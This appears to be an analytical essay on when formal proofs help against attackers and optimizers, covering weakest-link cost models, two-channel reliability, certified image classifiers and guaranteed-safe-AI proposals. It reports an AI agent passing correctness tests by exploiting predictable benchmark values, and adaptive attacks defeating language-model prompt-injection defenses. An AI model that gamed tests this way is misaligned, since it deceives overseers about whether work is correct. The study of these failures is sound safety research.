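A further objection concerns how the parts fit together. Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, argues that engineers don't build a well-designed secure system as a chain. A burglar who breaks a lock still has to get past the alarm. If an attacker must defeat several defenses on the way to a target, their costs add up, and the formula becomes:

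> cost of attack = the lowest total, over all routes, of the costs of the defenses on that route

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well such layers withstand many attempts. If each of n independent defenses fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past all of them is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. Even when each defense fails 43% of the time, adding three defenses offsets more than a tenfold increase in attempts. Attackers who learn do better, because if each defense stays broken once broken, the average number of attempts needed to get past all of them grows only in proportion to n, as it does for a searcher who finds four bytes one at a time. Lohn therefore relies on defenders to notice attackers and remove them.

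The unpacker does not currently benefit from layers, because an attacker who takes over the reader, the core or the runtime faces no further barrier. Lohn's figures also would not hold for layers that depend on the same false assumption, since those layers would fail together.

### A proof moves the question

The weakest-link argument applies to any protection, proven or not. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about AI safety, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a criticism specific to proofs. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool that tests programs on randomized inputs, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

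One proposal he criticizes would combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves an AI system is safe according to both. He replies that this moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which proposes a way to check software written by AI agents, concedes much of this. Its method relies on humans to approve the specification and uses evidence from the running software to correct the model.

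Moving a problem can make it easier, though. Without a proof, the developers of the unpacker's core must ask whether any of an enormous number of inputs could make it write outside its memory. A proof reduces part of that question to whether the reader always passes the true length of a block, which somebody might settle by reading a few lines of code. The move is worthwhile when people can answer the new question more reliably than the old one.

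Hatfield-Dodds does not discuss attackers or optimizers that look for errors in a world model. It is reasonable to infer that such a search makes his criticism more serious, because a searcher can seek out the rare conditions that expose an error. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test because the benchmark used predictable values, which the program regenerated instead of storing. Although these checks were tests, Krentsel and colleagues say that a proof would not have supplied the missing requirement to store the data or corrected the assumption about the values.

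An optimizer also differs from the attacker in the minimum formula, who needs only one way in. The optimizer takes every shortcut that raises its score, so closing one can prevent a loss even while others remain open. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example, expanding the objective from two of the four attributes to three raises the total value from about 14.1 to 17.3. This helps because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. If one omitted attribute can fall without limit, protecting the others doesn't limit the total loss, and the weakest-link conclusion applies again.

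### Surroundings that resist description

Hatfield-Dodds's example of a hopeless world model concerns machines that make DNA. By his account, a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring a proof that what these machines make is safe for humans. He estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

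Better science would solve only part of this problem. To predict what a molecule will do in a body, people need to know the state of that body as well as the laws that govern it, and bodies differ. Similarly, a proof about a machine's design does not show that the physical machine matches the design. Even an accurate description can go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update reduces the available memory.

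These difficulties are most serious for proofs that need a complete description. Many proofs need only a model broad enough to include whatever might happen. The core's theorem holds for every input block, so it doesn't depend on who sends files or why. Engineers who don't know exactly how hot a device will get can try to prove that it works across the whole plausible temperature range. But a broader model may include conditions in which the desired property is false, and then no proof exists.

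Another option is to prove a narrower claim. Proving that a machine refuses to make any DNA sequence on a fixed list would be far easier than proving that everything it makes is harmless, because checking a list only requires comparing sequences, while proving harmlessness requires predicting their biological effects. But an attacker could then look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

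### What the same effort could have bought

Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spend time on threat modelling than on arguing that a world model is accurate. Threat modelling means asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or would not be a problem. His preference makes sense under the weakest-link formula. Developers can learn from a threat model that the reader is the easiest way into the unpacker, which they need to know before they decide what to prove. The first kernel proofs took 20 person-years, and that would be a lot of work to put into a part that attackers may ignore.

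Stating a theorem requires people to write down their assumptions, which can expose omissions, as it did in Tokeneer's specification. But working on a proof draws attention mainly to the part being proved. For example, someone can prove that the core decompresses correctly without asking whether the reader might overwrite a system file.

The argument about money also weakens as proofs get cheaper. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Krentsel and colleagues expect that as AI agents make software cheap to write, human judgment and realistic evaluation will be the scarce resources. If agents can also write the proofs, a proof no longer uses up the budget for threat modelling, but people still have to spend time checking that the theorem states the property they want. If those are the same people who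 understand the threats, proofs and threat modelling still compete for their time.

### Whether a published list guides the attacker

The developers of seL4 publish the assumptions behind their proofs, and a careful safety case would contain a similar list, which an attacker can also read.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, examine what happens when attackers learn from a defender's analysis. In one example, the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker carries out the one in the middle. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attacks that the defender thought most likely then never happen. In another example, the attacker doesn't know what will work and tries whatever the defender has rated most likely to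 succeed. Even a random ranking would then come true.

Brown and Cox write about terrorism and do not mention proofs, so applying their argument to lists of assumptions is an inference. Such a list could save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose a system has one flaw, equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, and the attacker checks them one at a time. Finding the flaw takes about 500 checks on average. If a list correctly narrows the possibilities to 20 places, the average falls to about 10.

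A list of assumptions reveals less to attackers than a list of known flaws, because it doesn't identify which assumptions are false. Attackers could also guess many of the assumptions themselves. For example, any proof about software relies on the processor working.

Defenders can use the same list, and they have it first. Once they repair a false assumption, no attacker can exploit it, although defenders have to deal with every entry while an attacker needs only one that fails. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that important assumptions be "explicit, monitored, and versioned", because changes in software and hardware can make true ones false. Keeping the list secret would also cause accidents, because programmers working on the reader can't reliably give the core the true length of each block if nobody has told them that the core's proof depends on it.

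Another of Brown and Cox's examples concerns how to use such information. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from B to 100,000, or the deaths from either plan to 200,000. If the attacker has no way to learn more, B is the obvious choice and the defender should concentrate on it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it won't and switch to A. Protecting against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, and protecting against both saves 576,000. Similarly, someone with a list of assumptions should avoid putting all their resources into the most likely failure if attackers can test the assumptions themselves.

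Brown and Cox also suggest that better information can make attackers less dangerous. In their example, if the attacker can find out in advance whether each of two plans will work, there is a 28% chance that neither will and that no attack takes place. They call this the lowest risk in the example, but by their own figures the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because the attacker no longer wastes an attempt on a plan that would fail. Their related suggestion that credible information about countermeasures can deter attackers is more convincing. When somebody proves an item on a list of unverified parts, as has happened with the compiler on some versions of seL4, its removal from the list might deter attackers.

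*Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes withholding the materials used to check software from the AI agent that writes it. An agent that knows which inputs a test will use can write a program that works only on those inputs. There is less reason to hide a theorem from the agent, because if the proof checker is sound, the agent can pass only by writing a program that has the stated property for every input the environment model allows.

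## The case that proven parts become more valuable

Attackers and AI agents gain little from reading a theorem. A list of tested inputs helps them because they can try inputs that aren't on it, but no input within the scope of a sound proof will cause a failure the proof rules out. On this view, searching for failures destroys the value of most other evidence but not of a proof, so a proven component is worth more against an adversary than the record of accidents would suggest.

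### Evidence that a searcher can get around

Testers who find five inputs that crash a program know that at least five such inputs exist. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that security needs an upper limit on their number, and that establishing one requires verification.

Tests on random inputs can set an upper limit only on the share of inputs that fail. If a program passes 3,000 of these tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. But an attacker needs only one failing input, and even if more testing lowered that limit to one in a trillion, over 10^228 of the possible 100-byte inputs might still cause a failure.

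The limit also holds only while inputs follow the same distribution as in the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. We can be about 63% confident that it fails less than once per million miles of similar driving. But human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and the record would then no longer apply, even though those drivers aren't trying to cause a crash. Dalrymple and colleagues add that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for several months.

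Cryptographers already account for attackers who search for weaknesses when they define security. Their formal definitions typically cover every possible attacker within stated limits on computation, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

A short calculation shows where this view parts from the weakest-link argument. Let s be the chance that a searcher would find a failure in some component, and q the chance that the searcher succeeds in another way, through a different component or a false assumption. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds with probability s + q − sq. A proof of the component leaves only q, so it lowers the probability by:

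> s(1 − q)

Suppose the component fails on one input in a million. For a single random input, s is one in a million and the proof makes almost no difference. After 10 million random tries, s is close to 1. If q is then 0.2, the proof has cut the chance of a successful attack from near certainty to 20%. The weakest-link argument in effect relies on q being close to 1 for any serious attacker, in which case the proof again makes almost no difference. The two views therefore differ mainly on how fast q rises as the search gets longer.

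Similar reasoning applies to optimizers. If tests decide which programs an AI agent may keep, the agent can keep one that breaks a written requirement on an untested input, and it will choose that program if it is the fastest. Krentsel and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the requirement was right and the tests failed to enforce it, but a sound proof that the program meets the requirement would still prevent it. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple says that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to reward-hack than feedback from tests, because the AI must prove its program correct in all cases.

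An agent can still exploit a gap in the requirements. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which proposes formal specifications for AI agents that do research on data systems, argues that proofs make such gaps easier to repair. With a formal specification, the gap is in a precise document that developers can amend, whereas developers who rely on tests and an ambiguous prompt are left with a benchmark result they can't explain. For example, if the fastest unpacker fills the disk, developers can add a limit on output size to the specification, and every later version will need a proof that it respects that limit. But they first have to notice that the disk is full, and the proof doesn't help with that.

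### Plans to rest AI safety on proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) accept that security is only as good as its weakest link. They conclude that people should prove every link that a hostile AI system could use, including the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the chips used for powerful AI run only programs that come with a valid proof that they meet a formal specification. Secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesizers and other dangerous devices would check each action against a formal rule before allowing it. AI systems may write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Nobody has to trust those AI systems, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a small program can check any one of them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI system, however intelligent,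 can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible.

These proofs would form layers. In one example, terrorists use AI to make and spread a virus, and a proof requirement could stop them at the design software, the chips, the DNA synthesizer or the drones. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless is serious for one of these layers, but a rule that keeps drones away from a city doesn't require a model of the human body.

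Tegmark and Omohundro go further and claim that safety probably requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of steps can violate it, and a powerful AI may well find that sequence.

For a finite machine, the first part is right. If the property holds, a list of every state with a check of each would prove it. But the list may be too long for any computer to produce, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever have the proof. The theorem also doesn't show how long it would take to find an existing violation. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone checking a proof. They argue more persuasively that people would then have to judge its safety from other evidence, which an adversary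 can manufacture.

They are too optimistic about specifications. They say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That may be so, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the break-in doesn't contradict the theorem.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, develop the proposal into a general framework called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has the same three parts as the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticizes: a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes the environment, including the AI system's effects on it. The verifier may produce a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

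A world model can include a set of possible human behaviors without predicting which will occur, which is how the core's theorem treats files. Attackers then gain nothing by behaving strangely, as long as the set includes what they do.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can make plans reliable enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a harmful plan needs an accurate model of only one route to harm, while a guarantee has to cover all of them.

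They illustrate the reply about uncertainty with a formula. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least:

> (1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a thousand, this falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Like Sienicki and Sienicki's limit on the error in a score, ε has to hold for whatever an optimizer does, not only for typical behavior.

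Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that optimization can exploit errors in specifications too, and say that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for a system that plans well. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimize further. Once a program has met a fixed limit on memory use, the specification gives it no reason to use even less. (It may still have some other score to raise, such as speed.)

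Several of these authors have since worked on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research program that Dalrymple launched, and its aims have changed. The program originally planned to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. It also relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now says events have falsified. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs the program, says in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The program now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and has offered funding for teams to attack the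 results. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, and plans tools to help people check them.

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, has also become more hopeful about AI systems themselves. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, he says AI development is now likely to produce systems with broadly good values, though he considers the remaining 5–8% risk unacceptable.

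These changes concern how likely governments are to require proofs and how likely AI is to be hostile. None of them is a retraction of the argument from universal coverage. If AI is unlikely to be hostile, protection against hostile AI is less urgent, but human attackers with AI tools remain a threat, which the program's turn to cybersecurity addresses.

### A possibly perfect channel behind a tested one

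A proven component can also back up one that is too complicated to prove. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyze this arrangement, which they encountered in nuclear safety. Sizewell B, a British power station, has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Either can shut down the reactor. The primary system was too complex for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most one in a thousand times that the reactor needed to shut down. The backup was simple enough that engineers might have been able to claim it had no design faults.

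If both channels have faults, engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates to get the system's. Suppose both channels fail on the same one demand in a thousand, because it is especially difficult, and on no others. The whole system then also fails on one demand in a thousand, whereas multiplying the rates would give one in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by describing the second channel with a different kind of probability. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly selected demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. They make the pessimistic assumption that if B is imperfect, it fails whenever A does. Then:

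> P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

Multiplying pA by pB is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Somebody who already knows pB would not revise it after learning that A failed on a particular demand. If pA is 10^-3 and pB is 10^-2, the system fails on a random demand with probability at most 10^-5.

If an adversary picks a demand on which A fails, the probability that A fails becomes 1, and the bound rises to pB, or 10^-2. Littlewood and Rushby derive their bound for random demands, so applying it to an adversary is an inference, but it follows from the same reasoning, since choosing a demand cannot change whether B is imperfect. The system is now a thousand times less safe by this measure, and all the remaining protection comes from B. But B now lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.01, a reduction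 a thousand times larger than the one it provided for random demands, from 0.001 to 0.00001.

An ordinary tested backup might look just as good until somebody searches. Compare B with a backup that fails on one demand in a hundred, independently of A:

| Demands | A alone fails | A and the tested backup both fail | A and the possibly perfect backup both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random demand | 0.1% | 0.001% | at most 0.001% |
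| One demand on which A fails | 100% | 1% | at most 1% |
| At least one of 500 different demands on which A fails | 100% | 99.3% | at most 1% |

More attempts don't help against a backup that may be perfect, because the backup either has a flaw or doesn't. This result is the strongest quantitative support for the view that proven parts become more valuable, but it depends on several conditions.

The bound holds only if pB covers everything that could make B fail. Littlewood and Rushby stress that a program with a valid proof of correctness may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. So pB must include the chance that the proof relies on a false assumption. Engineers can estimate pA by random testing, down to about 10^-4, but they have to judge pB from the quality of the proof, their confidence in the specification and the absence of failures in tests. When an adversary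 rather than chance selects the inputs, the bound depends entirely on this judgment.

The two channels may also share a flaw, such as a faulty sensor or a misunderstanding of what both are supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that such a flaw exists, and assume that the system will fail if it does. The total is then about C + pA × pB, and they suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value for C. Taken literally, C is the same when there is an adversary. But an assessor who chose a low value because sensors seldom give false readings would have to reconsider it if an attacker could feed false readings to both channels.

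Assessors may also be unable to treat pA and pB as independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers were careful, so that pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002, or careless, so that both are nine times as high. The averages are still 10^-3 and 10^-2, but the average of pA × pB is 1.64 × 10^-5, which is 64% more than the product of the averages. This complication disappears against an adversary who can always make A fail, because then only the average of pB matters.

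Finally, the bound covers only failures to act. If either channel can shut down a reactor, an attacker who wants an unnecessary shutdown needs to fool only one, and the weakest-link formula applies again.

The unpacker's developers could give it a second channel by adding a small proven guard that lets the reader write only inside one folder. An attacker who took over the reader would then have to defeat the guard before overwriting a system file. The guard would help little if it and the reader relied on the same faulty runtime, the kind of shared flaw that C represents.

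### Image classifiers with and without certificates

Image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, offer a way to check this view. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label, and researchers have proposed many defenses, most of which relied on tests. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018) among others. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that tests can mislead because a classifier that resists a quick attack may still be vulnerable to one that uses more computation.

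Defenses for language models have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defense marks trusted text so that the model can recognize it, and another repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Fixed sets of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

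A *certified* defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated range alters the label. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early method that its developers demonstrated only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units, the internal elements that do the computing. A later method handled much larger networks, partly by assuming that only some of the units matter for each picture. It could miss an attack that works through one of the ignored units.

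*Randomized smoothing* avoids that assumption because it doesn't look inside the network. It adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and reports the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies, more than half, receive the label "cat". Then the reported label stays the same for any change to the picture whose length r satisfies:

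> r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers that make up the picture. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Changing the picture by a length r shifts all the noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and the other labels is flat and at right angles to the shift, and the share of copies labeled "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This is still more than half whenever r is below the limit, σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the designers can set.

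Within that limit no attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The tested defenses had no comparable guarantee. Adding more noise raises the limit but also makes pictures harder to recognize.

An attacker can still go outside the range. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.01 is a change of length 3.9, well beyond the limit of 1.16, although few people would notice it. Goodfellow and Papernot had warned about this problem. They explained that researchers choose small ranges because people agree that every picture inside them deserves the same label, but that the full region where that label is correct is larger and has a less regular shape.

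Ghiasi and colleagues attacked certified classifiers with changes outside the certified range. A changed picture can have its own certificate, because a certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. The certified ranges of two pictures with different labels cannot overlap, so if both have a limit of 1.16, the pictures must be at least 2.32 apart. The certificates therefore force an attacker to make a larger change, but the brightness example shows that a larger change need not be visible.

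Other attacks exploit rounding errors. Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In a common number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Jia and Rinard, and also Zombori and colleagues, used such errors to attack networks that had passed verification. An ordinary picture would seldom come close enough to the boundary between two labels for rounding to matter, but an attacker can search for one that does. A better proof can close this gap. If the designers prove an upper limit on the rounding error and certify a picture only when the margin between the labels exceeds it, rounding cannot change the certified label.

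No similar repair is in sight for requirements that lack a formal definition. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* describes a 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev attributes the difficulty to the practically endless ways to hide a harmful request in human language. His result limits the assurances that guaranteed safe AI could provide about a chatbot, but it doesn't contradict theorems about memory safety or small changes to pictures, because those properties have exact definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a formal rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people would still disagree about what counts as harm.

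## The case that it depends on what the remaining assumptions cost to break

In the weakest-link example, proving the unpacker's core added nothing to the cost of an attack until somebody replaced the file reader, and then it added $180,000. The third view generalizes from cases like this and holds that a proof helps a lot against searchers who could otherwise have broken the proven part but lack the resources to break anything else. The proof makes little difference against weaker searchers, who would have failed anyway, or stronger ones, who can get in another way.

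### The unpacker with failure rates

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a random try makes the reader fail once in 1,000 tries, the core once in 100,000 and the runtime once in 100 million. The failures are independent, and any one of them gives an attacker the whole machine. Proving a part rules out all of its failures. Nobody has proved the runtime, which stands in for everything the proofs assume.

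| What developers have proved | Chance that one random use fails | Chance that a search of 1 million independent tries finds a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.101001% | almost 100% |
| Only the core | 0.100001% | almost 100% |
| Only the reader | 0.001001% | 99.996% |
| Both | 0.000001% | 1.0% |

Proving the core removes 0.001 percentage points of risk from a random use, or one failure in 100,000 uses. Proving the reader removes a hundred times as much. Each reduction is the same whether or not the other part has been proved, so engineers who worry only about accidents can value each proof separately and add up the results.

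For the search, there is no natural way to divide the benefit between the two proofs. A million tries still produce about 1,000 failures in the reader if only the core is proven, and about 10 in the core if only the reader is proven. Either proof alone therefore lowers the searcher's chance of success by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the two together lower it by 99 points. Whichever proof is added second appears to account for nearly all of that reduction.

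### How the budget changes the result

The million tries were an arbitrary choice. The next table shows how much proving the core lowers the chance of failure, in percentage points, for other search budgets:

| Number of tries | If the reader is unproven | If the reader is proven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 9.5 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 63 |
| 1 million | almost 0 | 99 |
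| 10 million | almost 0 | 90 |
| 100 million | almost 0 | 37 |
| 1 billion | almost 0 | 0.005 |

Proving the core makes a large difference only if the searcher has enough tries to break an unproven core, which means well over 100,000, but too few to break the rest of the system. While the reader is unproven, the rest breaks after about 1,000 tries, so no number of tries meets both conditions. Once the reader is proven, breaking the rest takes about 100 million tries, so any number well above 100,000 and well below 100 million meets both. The benefit is largest at about 700,000 tries.

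How much each proof helps depends on how many tries the searcher has. At 10,000 tries, proving only the reader correct cuts the chance of failure from almost 100% to 9.5%. At a million tries, neither proof helps much without the other. At a billion, the runtime almost certainly fails, so neither proof helps.

That last result assumes the runtime definitely has a flaw. The 10^-8 could instead be an average over many runtimes, of which only one in 100,000 has any flaw. A billion tries against a randomly chosen runtime would then have only about a 0.001% chance of succeeding, and the proofs of the reader and the core would keep nearly all their value however long the search lasted.

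A guided search can have the opposite effect. If feedback lets a searcher reach the runtime's flaw in 5,000 tries, the 10^-8 figure greatly overstates the protection. A better measure is the effort needed to find the remaining flaws with the best search method an attacker is likely to have.

### Attackers who adjust their effort

Attackers can also change their effort in response to defenses. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model a defender who divides money between the two threats and a terrorist who decides how much effort to put into an attack. Better defenses don't change the strength of a storm, but they may lead a terrorist to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to do less, because attacking has become less worthwhile.

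Both responses can occur in the unpacker. Suppose each try costs a hundredth of a cent, and control of the machine is worth $100 to an attacker who knows the failure rates and stops after the first success. With nothing proven, success takes 990 tries on average and costs about 10 cents. Once developers prove the reader, the attacker needs about 100,000 tries, roughly a hundred times as many, but the attack is still worth making because it costs only $10. When developers also prove the core, the average cost rises to $10,000 and the attacker gives up, though one who values the machine at $1 million would continue.

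Zhuang and Bier point out that the attacker's response also affects how much defenders should spend on natural disasters. If the unpacker's developers can afford only one proof and expect this $100 attacker, neither proof will prevent the attack, so they should prove the reader because that would prevent more accidents.

The model assumes that effort has diminishing returns for both sides. Zhuang and Bier call this assumption crucial, and accept that it can fail where defenses need some minimum investment to become effective. The unpacker is such a case, because against a million tries the first proof adds almost no protection and the second adds almost all of it. Advice that depends on diminishing returns may therefore be wrong for proofs.

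### Dividing money among several weak points

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) uses a related model to calculate how best to divide a limited protection budget among several sites, assuming that each site's benefit rises in proportion to the money spent there. Defenders facing dangers that arise by chance should concentrate the money on priority sites, where it has the greatest effect, while those facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

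A small invented example shows why. An incident would do 10 units of damage at site A, 9 at site B and 8 at site C. Each million dollars spent on a site reduces its damage by 3 units at A, 2 at B and 1 at C, and the defender has $3 million:

| Spending | Damage at A, B and C | Average damage, if chance picks the site | Damage if an opponent picks the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at A | 1, 9, 8 | 6 | 9 |
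| $1 million at each | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

Golany and colleagues add that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. In this example, dividing it in proportion to the original damage gives an average of 6.9 and a worst case of 7.1, so it is not the best choice against either threat.

Developers cannot spread proofs as evenly as money, because half of a correctness proof guarantees nothing, although it may uncover mistakes. They can still aim to leave no part much easier to break than the others. In the unpacker, that means proving both the reader and the core or, if the money runs out after one, using a cheaper measure on the other. Limiting the number of files a stranger can submit would directly reduce the searcher's budget.

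Some tools and models don't account for this difference. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) mentions commercial systems from Skybox and RedSeal that helped companies decide which weaknesses to fix first, based on a model of an attacker who acts at random. Ranking the unpacker's parts this way would value the core's proof at a hundredth of the reader's. That is right for accidents, but when a searcher has a million tries, the reader's proof achieves almost nothing until the core has one too.

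### Letting attacks show what to repair

Developers who can't tell which part is weakest can wait to see which part is attacked and then fix it. In Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest-link model, attackers exploit the cheapest profitable weakness, and defenders may repair it afterwards. Their example is a system with 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, each subsequent one costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

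Defenders who know exactly what each attack costs do best to block the 11 cheapest, and they then suffer no attacks. The other 14 weaknesses remain, but the cheapest of them costs $26,000 to exploit, which is more than an attacker would gain, assuming the attacker gains what the defender loses. This matches the third view, on which a defender only needs to make the cheapest remaining attack cost more than success is worth.

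Uncertainty makes it hard to choose defenses in advance. At one fairly high level of uncertainty, defenders who must choose all their defenses at the start choose none and suffer an attack in every round. Defenders who can make repairs start with seven defenses and suffer attacks in about 16% of rounds. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses. If attackers use a broken unpacker to harm other people, waiting is less attractive for society than for the developers.

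Repairs can make an earlier proof valuable. Suppose the reader's failure rate of one in a thousand comes from ten flaws that contribute equally, and developers fix each one after an attacker uses it. The core's proof prevents none of those ten break-ins. After the tenth repair the reader has no flaws left, but without the proof, attackers would still break in through the core about once in every 100,000 tries. Developers who planned to repair the reader would undervalue the proof if they judged it by the first ten break-ins.

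Defenders in the model build more defenses before any attack when some of the cost is upfront, at least under moderate uncertainty. This may apply to proofs, which usually need a large initial investment in a specification and tools. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work before release, which it treats as reducing the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and raising the attacker's costs. A proof can do both, because it removes one route of attack and developers can use its list of assumptions to see which others to watch.

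### Parts that must all hold and layers that must all be broken

The unpacker's three parts are in series, meaning that breaking any one of them is enough, whereas in a layered arrangement an attacker has to break them all. If the same three parts were independent layers and the searcher had a million tries at each, the searcher would almost certainly break the reader and the core but would break the runtime only 1% of the time. With no layer proven, the whole attack would therefore succeed about 1% of the time. If any one layer were proven and the proof's assumptions held, the attack would always fail, and a second proof would add nothing.

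So the proofs that needed each other in series can replace each other in layers. (Real runtimes don't work as a separate layer, because the other parts rely on them.)

A second proof helps in layers if the first might rest on a false assumption. Suppose there are just the reader and the core, both proven, and each proof has a 1% chance of depending on a false assumption that the searcher would find. In series, these chances add up, so the attack succeeds about 2% of the time. In layers with independent assumptions, it succeeds 0.01% of the time. If both layers depend on the same assumption, the figure goes back up to 1%, as it does for a flaw shared by the channels in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel system.

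A layer also helps only if the attacker has to get through it to reach the target. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems*, which uses data on school shootings, finds that defenders facing random risks would invest more in outer layers than in inner ones. Against a strategic attacker, they would divide resources so that the attacker has no reason to prefer any layer. This resembles the advice of Golany and colleagues on strategic attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker who can go straight to an inner layer treats the layers as alternatives. For example, someone who tampers with the runtime before the developers install it never has to get past the reader.

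The proofs in the unpacker depend on each other so strongly because every failure is equally bad. Suppose developers isolate the reader so that an attacker who takes it over can damage only one folder. That failure costs $1,000, while a failure in the core still costs $1 million. A million tries will almost certainly break both. Proving the core then prevents almost all of the million-dollar loss, even though the reader remains easy to break. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping the code, credentials and resources whose compromise would be catastrophic in as small a region as possible, isolated from code written by AI agents. If the isolation works, proving that small region can be worthwhile without proving everything around it.

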